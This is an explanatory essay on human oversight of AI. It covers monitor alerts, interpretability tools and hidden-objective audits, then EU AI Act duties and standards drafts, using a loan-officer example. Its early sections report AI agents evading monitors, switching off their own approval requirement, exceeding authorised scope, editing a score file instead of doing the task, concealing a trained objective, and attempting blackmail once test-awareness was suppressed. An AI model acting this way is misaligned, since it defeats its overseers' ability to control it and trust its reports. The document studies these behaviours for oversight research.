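Reading those 54,218 tasks at two minutes each would take one person about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. OpenAI therefore uses a model to monitor all of Astra's work with tools, both inside the company and for customers. The system used inside the company pages people who can stop the work.

When a monitor screens agents' work, the human overseer's job becomes checking its alerts. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks, and 100 of them involve something harmful. A monitor catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 999 tasks. People now have 1,089 alerts to check. If they checked 1,089 tasks at random instead, they would expect to find about one harmful task, so the monitor helps a great deal. But only about one alert in twelve is real, which gives a tired reviewer a good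 reason to dismiss the next one. Even an alert reviewer can't catch the 10 harmful tasks the monitor missed, because those tasks are never sent for review.

Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning also make mistakes. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, long reasoning led the monitor to misjudge whether approval came before or after the model ran some code. In tests of Astra, a monitor that saw only the reasoning missed approvals that users gave later in the conversation. Some of Sol's reasoning looked suspicious because it described shortcuts the model had tried and reversed. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

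The person who receives an alert will probably read the monitor's summary before the original record, and perhaps instead of it. That summary is one language model's explanation of another. The experiments with doctors and reviewers give little reason to think people will reject a fluent summary that is wrong. A more useful alert would link each claim to the logged action or line of text behind it, so that the reader can check it in seconds.

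Whether the alert leads to an intervention depends on timing. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a system could block a flagged response, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. If the bank's agent has to wait for the monitor before it emails the translator, the officer can still stop the email. If the alert arrives an hour later, the officer is reviewing afterwards, in Baum and Laux's terms, even though the software is labelled live monitoring. OpenAI's system ranks problems by urgency and pages the company's security team only for the most urgent, so an alert ranked too low could have the same effect as a late one.

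A monitor may also have trouble interpreting the reasoning. In simulated cybersecurity tests that AISI ran, Astra's reasoning often discussed which targets were in scope, but the model still often went beyond them, so a monitor could not treat mentions of a rule as a sign of compliance. Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. AISI reduced violations from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 by stating more explicitly that the internet was off limits, which did not require anyone to read the reasoning.

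Approval steps need protection from the agent too. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to set up a recurring helper, and Astra switched off the requirement to get approval for each action. The bank could reasonably require the officer's approval to come through separate software that the agent cannot change.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the model's computations. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the model uses them.

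A probe is the simplest tool for reading a model's internals. Researchers label some examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the model's activations h for each, and fit a score w · h + b that separates the two groups. The probe consists only of the weights w and the constant b, so running it takes very little compute. However, it can find only what someone has thought to label, and its success shows that the information is present in the activations, not that the model acts on it.

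A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The patterns d, called features, stay the same for every text, and training pushes almost all of the amounts a to zero for any one text. Researchers name a feature by looking at passages in which it is strongly active. Ideally, a reader would get a short list of the concepts the model was using, including ones nobody had thought to look for.

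An attribution graph links features across layers to show which ones contributed to which others and to the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a version of its model Claude added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

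The answer was right and the method the model described works, so a person checking the sum would find nothing wrong, but the model hadn't used that method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The bank's agent might likewise describe the standard way of averaging a freelancer's income because lending manuals describe it, whether or not it had averaged anything.

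Researchers can test such a graph by changing the model's activations. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. They also found that Claude's written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched its internal computation. For the cosine of a large number, its written steps sometimes included a calculation that left no trace in the activations the researchers could examine.

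That last result is weaker than the Dallas one, because the tools capture only a fraction of a model's computation and could have missed the calculation. The tools are also slow to use. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and the translator's bank statements alone would be longer than that.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

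Sparse autoencoders have done worse than their supporters hoped. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests to a language model. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 requests, some disguised with tricks, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources with unfamiliar tricks. They expected the autoencoder-based detectors to cope better with the change, because detectors that use only a few meaningful features have less opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns.

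Instead, the ordinary probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on the new set, while detectors built on one or a few features did worse. Detectors using more features improved but generally still fell slightly short of the probe. The team became less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoder research and moved on to other work for the time being.

The autoencoders did help the team in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for punctuation. They fixed the data, which also helped the ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also uncover problems of this sort. Autoencoders may also have a more basic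 fault. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind comparison didn't test the main claim for sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make the best detector, and that the more valuable uses are those where nobody can collect labelled examples. His objection is reasonable, but those uses are also the hardest to check, which leaves less evidence in favour of autoencoders. A plain probe currently seems the better choice for an overseer who knows what to look for and has examples of it.

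### Audits before release

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tried to create a fair test of the harder use. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams of auditors to discover it. The objective was to satisfy certain biases in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model learned what the biases were and learned to conceal that it was satisfying them. Some auditors could examine the model's internals, and others could only use it from outside.

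Anthropic reports that the model tended not to reveal the objective when asked directly, but interpretability methods found features connected with it. This was a success, because auditors who relied on the model's own account could have missed the objective. However, Marks later said that searching by meaning, a much simpler technique, had also done well in the exercise, and concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised. An outside auditor might have access to that data, but a bank almost certainly would not.

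Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, re-examined the same model with a new tool called the Jacobian lens. It translates a model's activations into words that they would make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

which is how much a small change in that layer's activations alters the activations in the final layer. They average over many positions in 1,000 texts, so that the result reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one context. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

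On ordinary requests, including "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 for the model with the hidden objective. They never appeared for a comparison model without it. But the researchers already knew what the objective was. Most of the other top words in their examples were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor who didn't know what to look for might well have missed the two that mattered.

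The team also applied the lens to conversations from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" ranked high in the lens. A record of the edited file alone would have exposed the edit, but the lens adds evidence about whether it was an honest mistake, which an auditor needs to know before deciding what to fix.

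Perhaps the most useful result for auditors suggests that a clean record in a safety test may partly reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues put another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a staged situation that tempted it to blackmail an executive. It did so in none of 180 runs. Early in the text, words like "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in the lens. When the researchers removed the activation patterns for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Removing patterns can disturb a model in other ways, so this 7% rate is not an estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in a real situation.

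*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the lens as imperfect, partly because it can only identify concepts that correspond to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues add that well-practised behaviour might bypass the patterns the lens detects. A model could therefore have a hidden objective even if the lens doesn't reveal one.

External auditors also depend on what the developer lets them see. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. According to OpenAI, Apollo had not had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra and an older model referred to being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and Astra often referred to being tested.

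### What reaches the loan officer

Developers benefit most from these methods. They have the activations, the complete reasoning and the training data, and if they find a fault, they can retrain the model or postpone its release. Auditors get some of this access for a limited time. The bank's loan officer sees whatever the software company passes on, which may be a final answer and perhaps some of the reasoning. A bank that ran an open model on its own computers could read the activations too, but it would need specialists, because no loan officer could interpret an attribution graph in the time between one loan file and the next.

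Officers can still benefit from probes indirectly. Smith and colleagues expect ordinary probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute. A provider could run one during every case and turn its score into an alert. For example, it could train a probe to detect text in an applicant's documents meant to instruct the agent. The officer would need to know what the alert means and how often it is wrong, but not how the activations produced it.

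But the developers' monitors and audits mainly look for misbehaviour, such as deception, sabotage and unauthorised actions. The translator's refusal might involve none of these. An agent that mistakes three months without a payment for three months without work has made an honest mistake, which a monitor designed to detect bad intent isn't meant to flag. Astra's lower rate of serious flags, even if genuine, doesn't measure how often it misreads a freelancer's accounts.

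Reasoning text may help more with mistakes of this kind. If the agent writes "no income from March to May, so treat as unemployed", the officer can spot the error in seconds, even if the text is incomplete. The officer learns much less from reasoning that looks sound, because the text may omit the step that went wrong.

When the agent's reasoning doesn't help the officer find an error, the record of its actions is a better place to start. The surrounding software can log which documents the agent opened, which figures it copied and what it sent, without relying on the model's description of what it did. From that log, the officer could see that the agent had opened the statements of the closed account and never looked at the one that received the large payment in the fourth month. The officer doesn't need a probe or a longer chain of thought to find that error, but the software company has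 to keep the log in a form the officer can search.

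## What does the law say an overseer must be able to understand?

When the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply, the software company will have to tell the bank, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs. The Act contains no equally concrete duty to explain a score. It requires that people be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, but mostly lets the provider decide how to make that possible.

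| Article | Who has the duty | Whom it serves | What they should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough to interpret, with instructions for use |
| 14 | Provider | Overseer | A system that people can effectively oversee |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseer, and the people the system affects | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
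| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Transparency for the bank

Article 13 requires providers to make a system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. These must state how accurate the bank can expect the system to be, which known circumstances could affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. This information may help the translator's officer more than an explanation of an individual score. For example, a warning that the model performs worse for freelancers with irregular payments would give the officer a reason to check the translator's file before reading any list of factors.

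The instructions must describe the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". This seems to require providers to report such a feature if the system has one, not to build one. A provider whose network outputs only a score could plausibly omit the entry. The general requirement has no such condition, so the bank would have grounds to complain that it can't interpret the score, but probably not that the system lacks a factor list.

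A lot then depends on what "interpret" means, which the Act doesn't define. The risk note is enough, as it would be for NIST, if interpreting a 54 means knowing what it predicts, but not if it means knowing which facts produced the score. The words "use it appropriately" somewhat support the more demanding reading, because an officer who can't see that the model misread the gaps between payments will sometimes use the score badly. But Article 13 requires only "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", which it ties to the provider's and deployer's other obligations, and those don't set a level either.

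### Five things the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is more specific about the person doing the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- **Understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it.** The officer should know what the score predicts and be in a position to notice if refusals of freelancers suddenly double.
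- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The officer should remember that people tend to go along with a score.
- **Correctly interpret its output.** The officer should be able to tell what the 54 means for this applicant.
- **Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all.** The officer should be able to approve the translator despite her score.
- **Intervene in its operation or stop it safely.** If the income feed breaks down, someone should be able to halt the refusals.

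Only the third is about interpreting outputs, and there the Act mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account. It doesn't name a specific method. Depending on the system, a points table, a factor list, a counterfactual search or a well-written manual might each be enough.

There is a good argument for leaving the method open. The Act covers scoring models, medical scanners and agents, which need different explanations, and methods that look sound today may not hold up. If legislators had required SHAP, providers would have to use a method that performed close to random guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues used it to predict how a network responds to small changes. The drawback is that neither a provider nor an authority seeking to punish it for explaining too little can tell from the Act how much explanation is enough.

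The word "correctly" may set a stricter requirement than it appears to. Suppose the factor list puts the translator's debts at the top when the score actually depended on the income gap. An officer who reads the list exactly as the provider intended will still misinterpret the score. The provider could hardly claim that such a list enables correct interpretation, so the Act arguably requires some faithfulness, although it doesn't use that word. But nobody can enforce that requirement without deciding which test of faithfulness to use.

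Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can easily check whether two people signed, but establishing whether either of them understood why the system matched the face is as hard as it is with the loan officer.

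### What the bank owes its officer

Article 14 allows the provider to build an oversight measure into the system, such as an override button, or to identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of borderline files. Under Article 26, the bank must take appropriate measures to use the system according to the instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

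Poland's employment advisers lacked several of these. A manager's ban on overrides would be difficult to reconcile with Article 26's requirement to give overseers authority. It is less clear whether the article requires that overseers have enough time. An officer with two minutes per file arguably lacks the necessary support, but the article gives no figure and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the provider's measures. If the software company's instructions don't cover workload, the bank has little guidance.

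Article 26 also obliges deployers to monitor the system, to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A financial institution meets the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, but it must still assign competent overseers.

### A duty to make people aware of their own bias

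Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. Their main complaint is that the Act makes providers, rather than deployers or both, responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, even though it occurs at the deployer, where the overseer works. The software company controls the screen and the instructions and can warn the officer about over-reliance, but the bank controls workload, training and the working environment, all of which psychologists have linked to the bias.

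Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Articles 14 and 26 together. They argue that if the bank must give its officers the necessary competence, training and support, it must also make them aware of automation bias, so far as it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, which seems about right. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but training in oversight would seem to serve little purpose if it left the subject out.

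Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the duty as one of notification and meet it with a paragraph in the manual. They point out that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system *effectively*, so a warning that changes nothing shouldn't count. This is persuasive as an account of the article's purpose, but it stretches the words "remain aware", because an officer can be aware of automation bias and still have no time to counter it. They accept that some of the best remedies, such as a lighter workload, may not raise awareness, and they criticize the Act's narrow wording.

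A provider could also make officers too wary of the system. If the screen casts doubt on every output, officers will override more correct decisions, which will harm the bank and its applicants. The Act doesn't mention the opposite bias, distrust of algorithms. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes so long as machines don't end up making the decisions.

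The duty's weakest point appears to be enforcement. A breach could bring a substantial fine, but an authority would have to prove something about an overseer's state of mind. One decision rarely shows automation bias, since an officer who upheld the translator's refusal may have deferred to the score or may have read the file and agreed with it. Psychologists usually establish this bias by experiment, but re-creating a bank's working conditions for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely instead on experts who review the records, including the warnings that overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. Two hundred confirmations at five seconds each would be fairly strong evidence of bias, but two minutes each would prove very little, because an officer can spend that long on a file without thinking about it.

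To call a decision biased, someone also has to know what the unbiased decision would have been. In a hiring example used by Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider treats its system's selections as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test, yet the overseer lets the list stand. With so few applicants, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer may have reasonably judged that the gap meant nothing. EU discrimination law also doesn't require the overseer to use the provider's threshold. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can show that the overseer deferred too much to the system.

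Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards that will support the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. That would stop the duty from going out of date, but it might not make it much clearer, because the experiments often disagree. They say that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would want to prescribe something so costly. They favour standards partly because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. Legislators did amend it a year later, but left Article 14 unchanged.

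### Spain's forced errors

Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a cheaper kind of test in its non-binding guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025). Providers would build in a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer runs it before the system goes live, and again in training, to see whether people notice. In the guideline's example, the system proposes an insulin dose that doesn't suit a patient's abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the mistake and enter the right dose. A bank could run the same test with a freelancer whom the system wrongly refuses.

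Planting errors partly solves the problem of proof, because whoever plants them knows the right answers and can count how many people find. AESIA confines the mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could become a real one. But people who know they are in a test will probably look harder than they would on an ordinary day with 200 files. The guideline also gives no pass mark, so a bank whose officers caught three errors in ten would not know whether that was acceptable.

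AESIA recommends helping people interpret outputs by starting with general information and moving to the particular case, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals. It usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when the volume is high. The evidence on rubber-stamping gives reason to doubt that advice. A more useful suggestion is that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did, which would give Laux and Ruschemeier's experts records to examine.

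### What the translator can ask for

The officer and the translator need explanations for different purposes. The officer has to find out whether a refusal is wrong while it is still easy to change, and can look at the model's documentation and the bank's records. The translator, who has never seen the system, hears about the refusal afterwards and needs to know whether to contest it and on what grounds.

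Article 86 gives people like her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must explain the system's role in its decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Read literally, this doesn't require the bank to explain the model. "Our system scored you 54, our minimum is 60, and an officer confirmed the refusal because of your irregular income" might satisfy it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let consumers challenge the decision effectively, which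 would take more than a statement like this.

The EU Court of Justice has already heard a case on an older right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. An Austrian court held that the company had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the judgment declined to act because it thought the company had already done enough. She challenged that decision, and the Vienna court hearing her challenge asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose to her.

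The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claimed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers. National law could not automatically exclude access because a trade secret was involved.

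The words "actually applied" are the important part for the translator. If the bank gave a respectable reason for the refusal afterwards but the score came from something else, that reason would not meet the standard. The suggestion about different data is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness, since hearing that she would have passed with no debts wouldn't lead her to the error. Hearing about the three months without income would help her more, because she is the person most likely to know what is wrong with that.

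The GDPR right that the Court interpreted applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and that may include the bank's decision even if its officer made it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Court asked in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA whether the automated score was decisive for the final decision, even if someone had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a bank could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions in the GDPR's sense.

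Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, so it matters most when a person plays some real part in the decision. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* may narrow the right further, to decisions "based mainly upon" the system's output. The article itself doesn't contain the word "mainly", and a recital can guide interpretation but can't override the text. If courts follow the recital, the translator's right to an explanation would be strongest when the officer merely confirmed the score, and could disappear if the officer examined her file and formed an independent view. That is defensible, because careful oversight gives her some of the protection that the explanation is meant to provide. It also means the bank has to know how its officers actually decide before it can tell which right she has.

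### When the duties start

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed them by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). Its recitals list the late preparation of standards as one of the reasons. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

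The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* covers the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that decide this don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A bank that received a request today could argue that the right has no content yet, although it couldn't make that argument about the GDPR right.

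The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Article 26's stricter wording on competence and training will matter more for overseers of high-risk systems.

### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is more explicit about what an explanation should contain. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, must have a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the data used to train it. They must also provide for human management and supervision. But the duty to explain applies only as far as is technically feasible, so a company with an opaque model may be allowed to explain less than one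 with a points table. In the United States, lenders must state their principal reasons for a refusal, whatever model they use. This duty is firmer than anything in Article 13, but it protects the applicant and doesn't specify what a loan officer should understand before sending the refusal.

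## What will the European standards on transparency and human oversight require?

The AI Act requires that a loan officer be able to interpret a score correctly, but it doesn't specify how a provider should achieve or prove this. It leaves that detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Neither the transparency standard nor the human oversight standard is finished, but the Commission's instructions and the table of contents of the human oversight draft are public. The table of contents lists a clause on testing for automation bias, which the Act doesn't explicitly require.

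### From a request to a legal presumption

EU product laws usually state results and leave the methods to standards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management for AI providers, defines an "essential requirement" as a result to attain or a hazard to deal with, "without specifying the technical solutions for doing so". (The letters "pr" mark a draft, so the finished version is EN 18286.)

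The Commission starts the process by sending a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. They can decline the request. If they accept, a committee drafts the standards, in this case Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Its ongoing projects are confidential, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The committee has also been sending its drafts to the Commission before outsiders can comment on them.

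The public enquiry comes next. The national bodies make the draft available, collect comments and vote. The draft passes only if enough members support it and those members represent a large enough share of the population. The committee then works through the comments, and a second vote usually follows. Every national body has to adopt the published text as its own standard, so the same document will be DIN EN 18229-3 in Germany and BS EN 18229-3 in Britain.

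A published standard gives a provider a legal advantage only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission does this after checking that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. A system that conforms to the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the law and lists any relevant requirements it leaves out. If the annex to an oversight standard didn't cover the duty on automation bias, the software company would have to show in another way that it had met that duty.

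For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider assess its own system. The software company will therefore be the first to judge whether the officer can interpret the score, and a vague clause would give it a lot of discretion.

### Two sentences on human oversight

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), dated 23 June 2025, contains the current instructions. It requests standards in ten areas, including transparency and human oversight. All of these standards must contain technical specifications "with an appropriate level of detail" and, where applicable, testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance.

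The part on human oversight is only two sentences long. It requires CEN and CENELEC to set up specifications for human oversight that cover all the elements of Article 14. The part on transparency does the same for Article 13. The part on accuracy has four paragraphs, which define the term and require providers to choose accuracy metrics, declare them, and measure and validate them reliably.

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), written while legislators were still negotiating the Act, had more to say about oversight and less about accuracy:

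| Subject | December 2022 draft | June 2025 request |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Measures that let users understand, monitor, interpret, assess and intervene; where justified, measures specific to certain systems; a check by two people for remote biometric identification | Cover all elements of Article 14 |
| Transparency | Designs that let users understand the output; instructions that distinguish professional from lay users and give each enough to interpret the output | Cover all elements of Article 13 |
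| Accuracy | Let providers declare metrics and levels; where justified, tools and metrics for certain systems | The same, and also require providers to select metrics and to measure and validate them reliably |

Most of the cuts have an innocent explanation. In 2022 the Commission had no final law to cite, so it had to describe what it wanted. By 2025 it could cite an article with much the same content. It treated data governance, logging and robustness the same way, so it didn't single out oversight.

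But Article 14 doesn't replace everything that the Commission removed. In the 2022 draft, the Commission asked for oversight measures designed for particular kinds of system, which might have produced a clause on credit scoring. The general part of the 2025 request still states that the section on human oversight sets specific requirements for such "vertical" specifications, but that section contains none. The same statement appears in the 2022 draft, so it is probably a leftover. The drafters may still write rules for particular sectors, but the section on oversight doesn't oblige them to.

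A standard could also follow the instruction to cover every element of Article 14 by devoting a clause to each of the five things an overseer must be able to do, yet give an assessor no way to check any of them. The general rule about verifiable criteria is supposed to prevent that, but it holds only "where applicable", and the drafters might decide that no such criteria apply to a person's understanding. That decision would be hard to defend, because a provider can plant cases of wrongly refused freelancers among test files, as Spain's AI agency recommends, and count how many the officers find.

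Other general rules limit what the drafters can demand. The standards must reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission defines as accepted good practice in the field, not necessarily the latest experimental research. That probably rules out requiring attribution graphs for now. It also gives the drafters a reason to say little about faithfulness, since researchers still disagree about how to measure it. The standards must also cover at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from, so the drafters are more likely to list several kinds of explanation than to prescribe one.

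The drafters can define "interpret", because the request lets standards define terms the Act leaves undefined, as long as the definitions don't contradict the Act's intent. They should take their terms from international standards as far as possible. But the request warns against basing a harmonised standard on an international one that doesn't fit the Act's purpose.

### One draft becomes three

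prEN 18229, the *AI trustworthiness framework*, will cover transparency and oversight. According to DIN, work began on 9 April 2024 on a single framework of terms, concepts and high-level requirements. JTC 21 circulated a working draft to national experts that November, and StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) asked them for comments within four weeks.

By February 2026 the framework had two parts. ETUC describes Part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness. The committee had already revised Part 1 and sent it to the Commission, the last step before the enquiry. It then divided the document further. On 11 March, the Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), registered a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. Part 1 covered only logging by the time it went to enquiry on 28 May, according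 to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The next day, DIN opened a project for a Part 3 on human oversight alone. In July, a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed logging, transparency and human oversight as Parts 1, 2 and 3.

The catalogue entries don't give a reason for the division. Splitting the standard may have let the committee send out the parts that were ready. Logging is largely a technical matter, and it no longer has to wait for agreement on what an overseer must understand. But the division also means that other documents quickly go out of date. For example, AESIA's December 2025 oversight guideline refers readers to Part 1 for human oversight, which Part 1 no longer covers.

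The division matters more for interpretation. Article 13 requires a system that the bank can interpret, and Article 14 requires that the officer be able to interpret it correctly, so Part 2 and Part 3 both have to deal with the score of 54. The European Commission wants the standards to form one system, but a clause that merely refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. If Part 3 sent readers to Part 2 for everything about interpreting outputs, it couldn't offer a presumption of conformity on that point by itself.

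### What the human oversight draft covers

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists every clause of the Part 3 draft. The oversight requirements run from page 13 to page 26. The draft calls the overseer a "designated person". The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but the bank would need to read the clauses themselves to answer the questions each heading raises.

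| Clause | Subject | What the bank would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2 | Reaction timeframe | How long the officer must have before a refusal takes effect |
| 5.2.4 | Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What has to replace the officer if nobody could act in time |
| 5.2.5 | Overload and conflict | Whether there is any limit on files per officer |
| 5.3 | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring | Which of these a credit-scoring system needs |
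| 5.4 | Measures that the deployer carries out | How much risk the provider may leave to the bank |
| 5.5.2 | Testing for automation bias | Who runs the test, on whom, and what counts as failing |
| 5.6 | Interpretation of outputs, interpretation tools and training material | Whether the officer must get reasons for a score or only its meaning |
| 5.7 | Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition | Whether an override reliably stops the letter |

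The clause on reaction time follows one on identifying risk scenarios, which suggests that the time an overseer needs will depend on the harm. At the bank, it might be the hours before the system sends the day's refusals. For software that blocks suspicious card payments, it might be a fraction of a second, and a lending agent could email a decision before anyone had read an alert. Judging by its heading, clause 5.2.4 allows for cases where people can't step in live, but it isn't clear from the heading whether the provider must then add automatic safeguards or may only document the problem and rely on a later review.

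The heading "Overload and conflict" is harder to interpret. It could equally refer to an overseer's workload, to an overseer who receives too many alerts at once, or to two overseers who give the system contradictory instructions. If it covers workload, a rule could help an officer with 200 files a day more than any explanation would, because the Act sets no workload limit.

The draft's categories of measure resemble the arrangements that Baum and Laux distinguish. Retrospective review matches their arrangement of reviewing decisions afterwards, and the other two seem to match having a person on the loop. No category is clearly meant for the bank that holds every refusal until the officer signs it, although continuous monitoring may be broad enough to include it. The choice of category could decide the translator's case. If the draft lets a provider choose retrospective review for credit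 scoring, the officer might not see her file until after the refusal had gone out.

### Testing for automation bias

The draft has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", although Laux and Ruschemeier had doubted that standards bodies would want to prescribe such tests.

How much further depends partly on whether the clause requires providers to test ("shall") or only recommends it ("should"). The clause might also call for only a single test in the provider's laboratory, which would show little about how an officer performs at the end of a long day at the bank.

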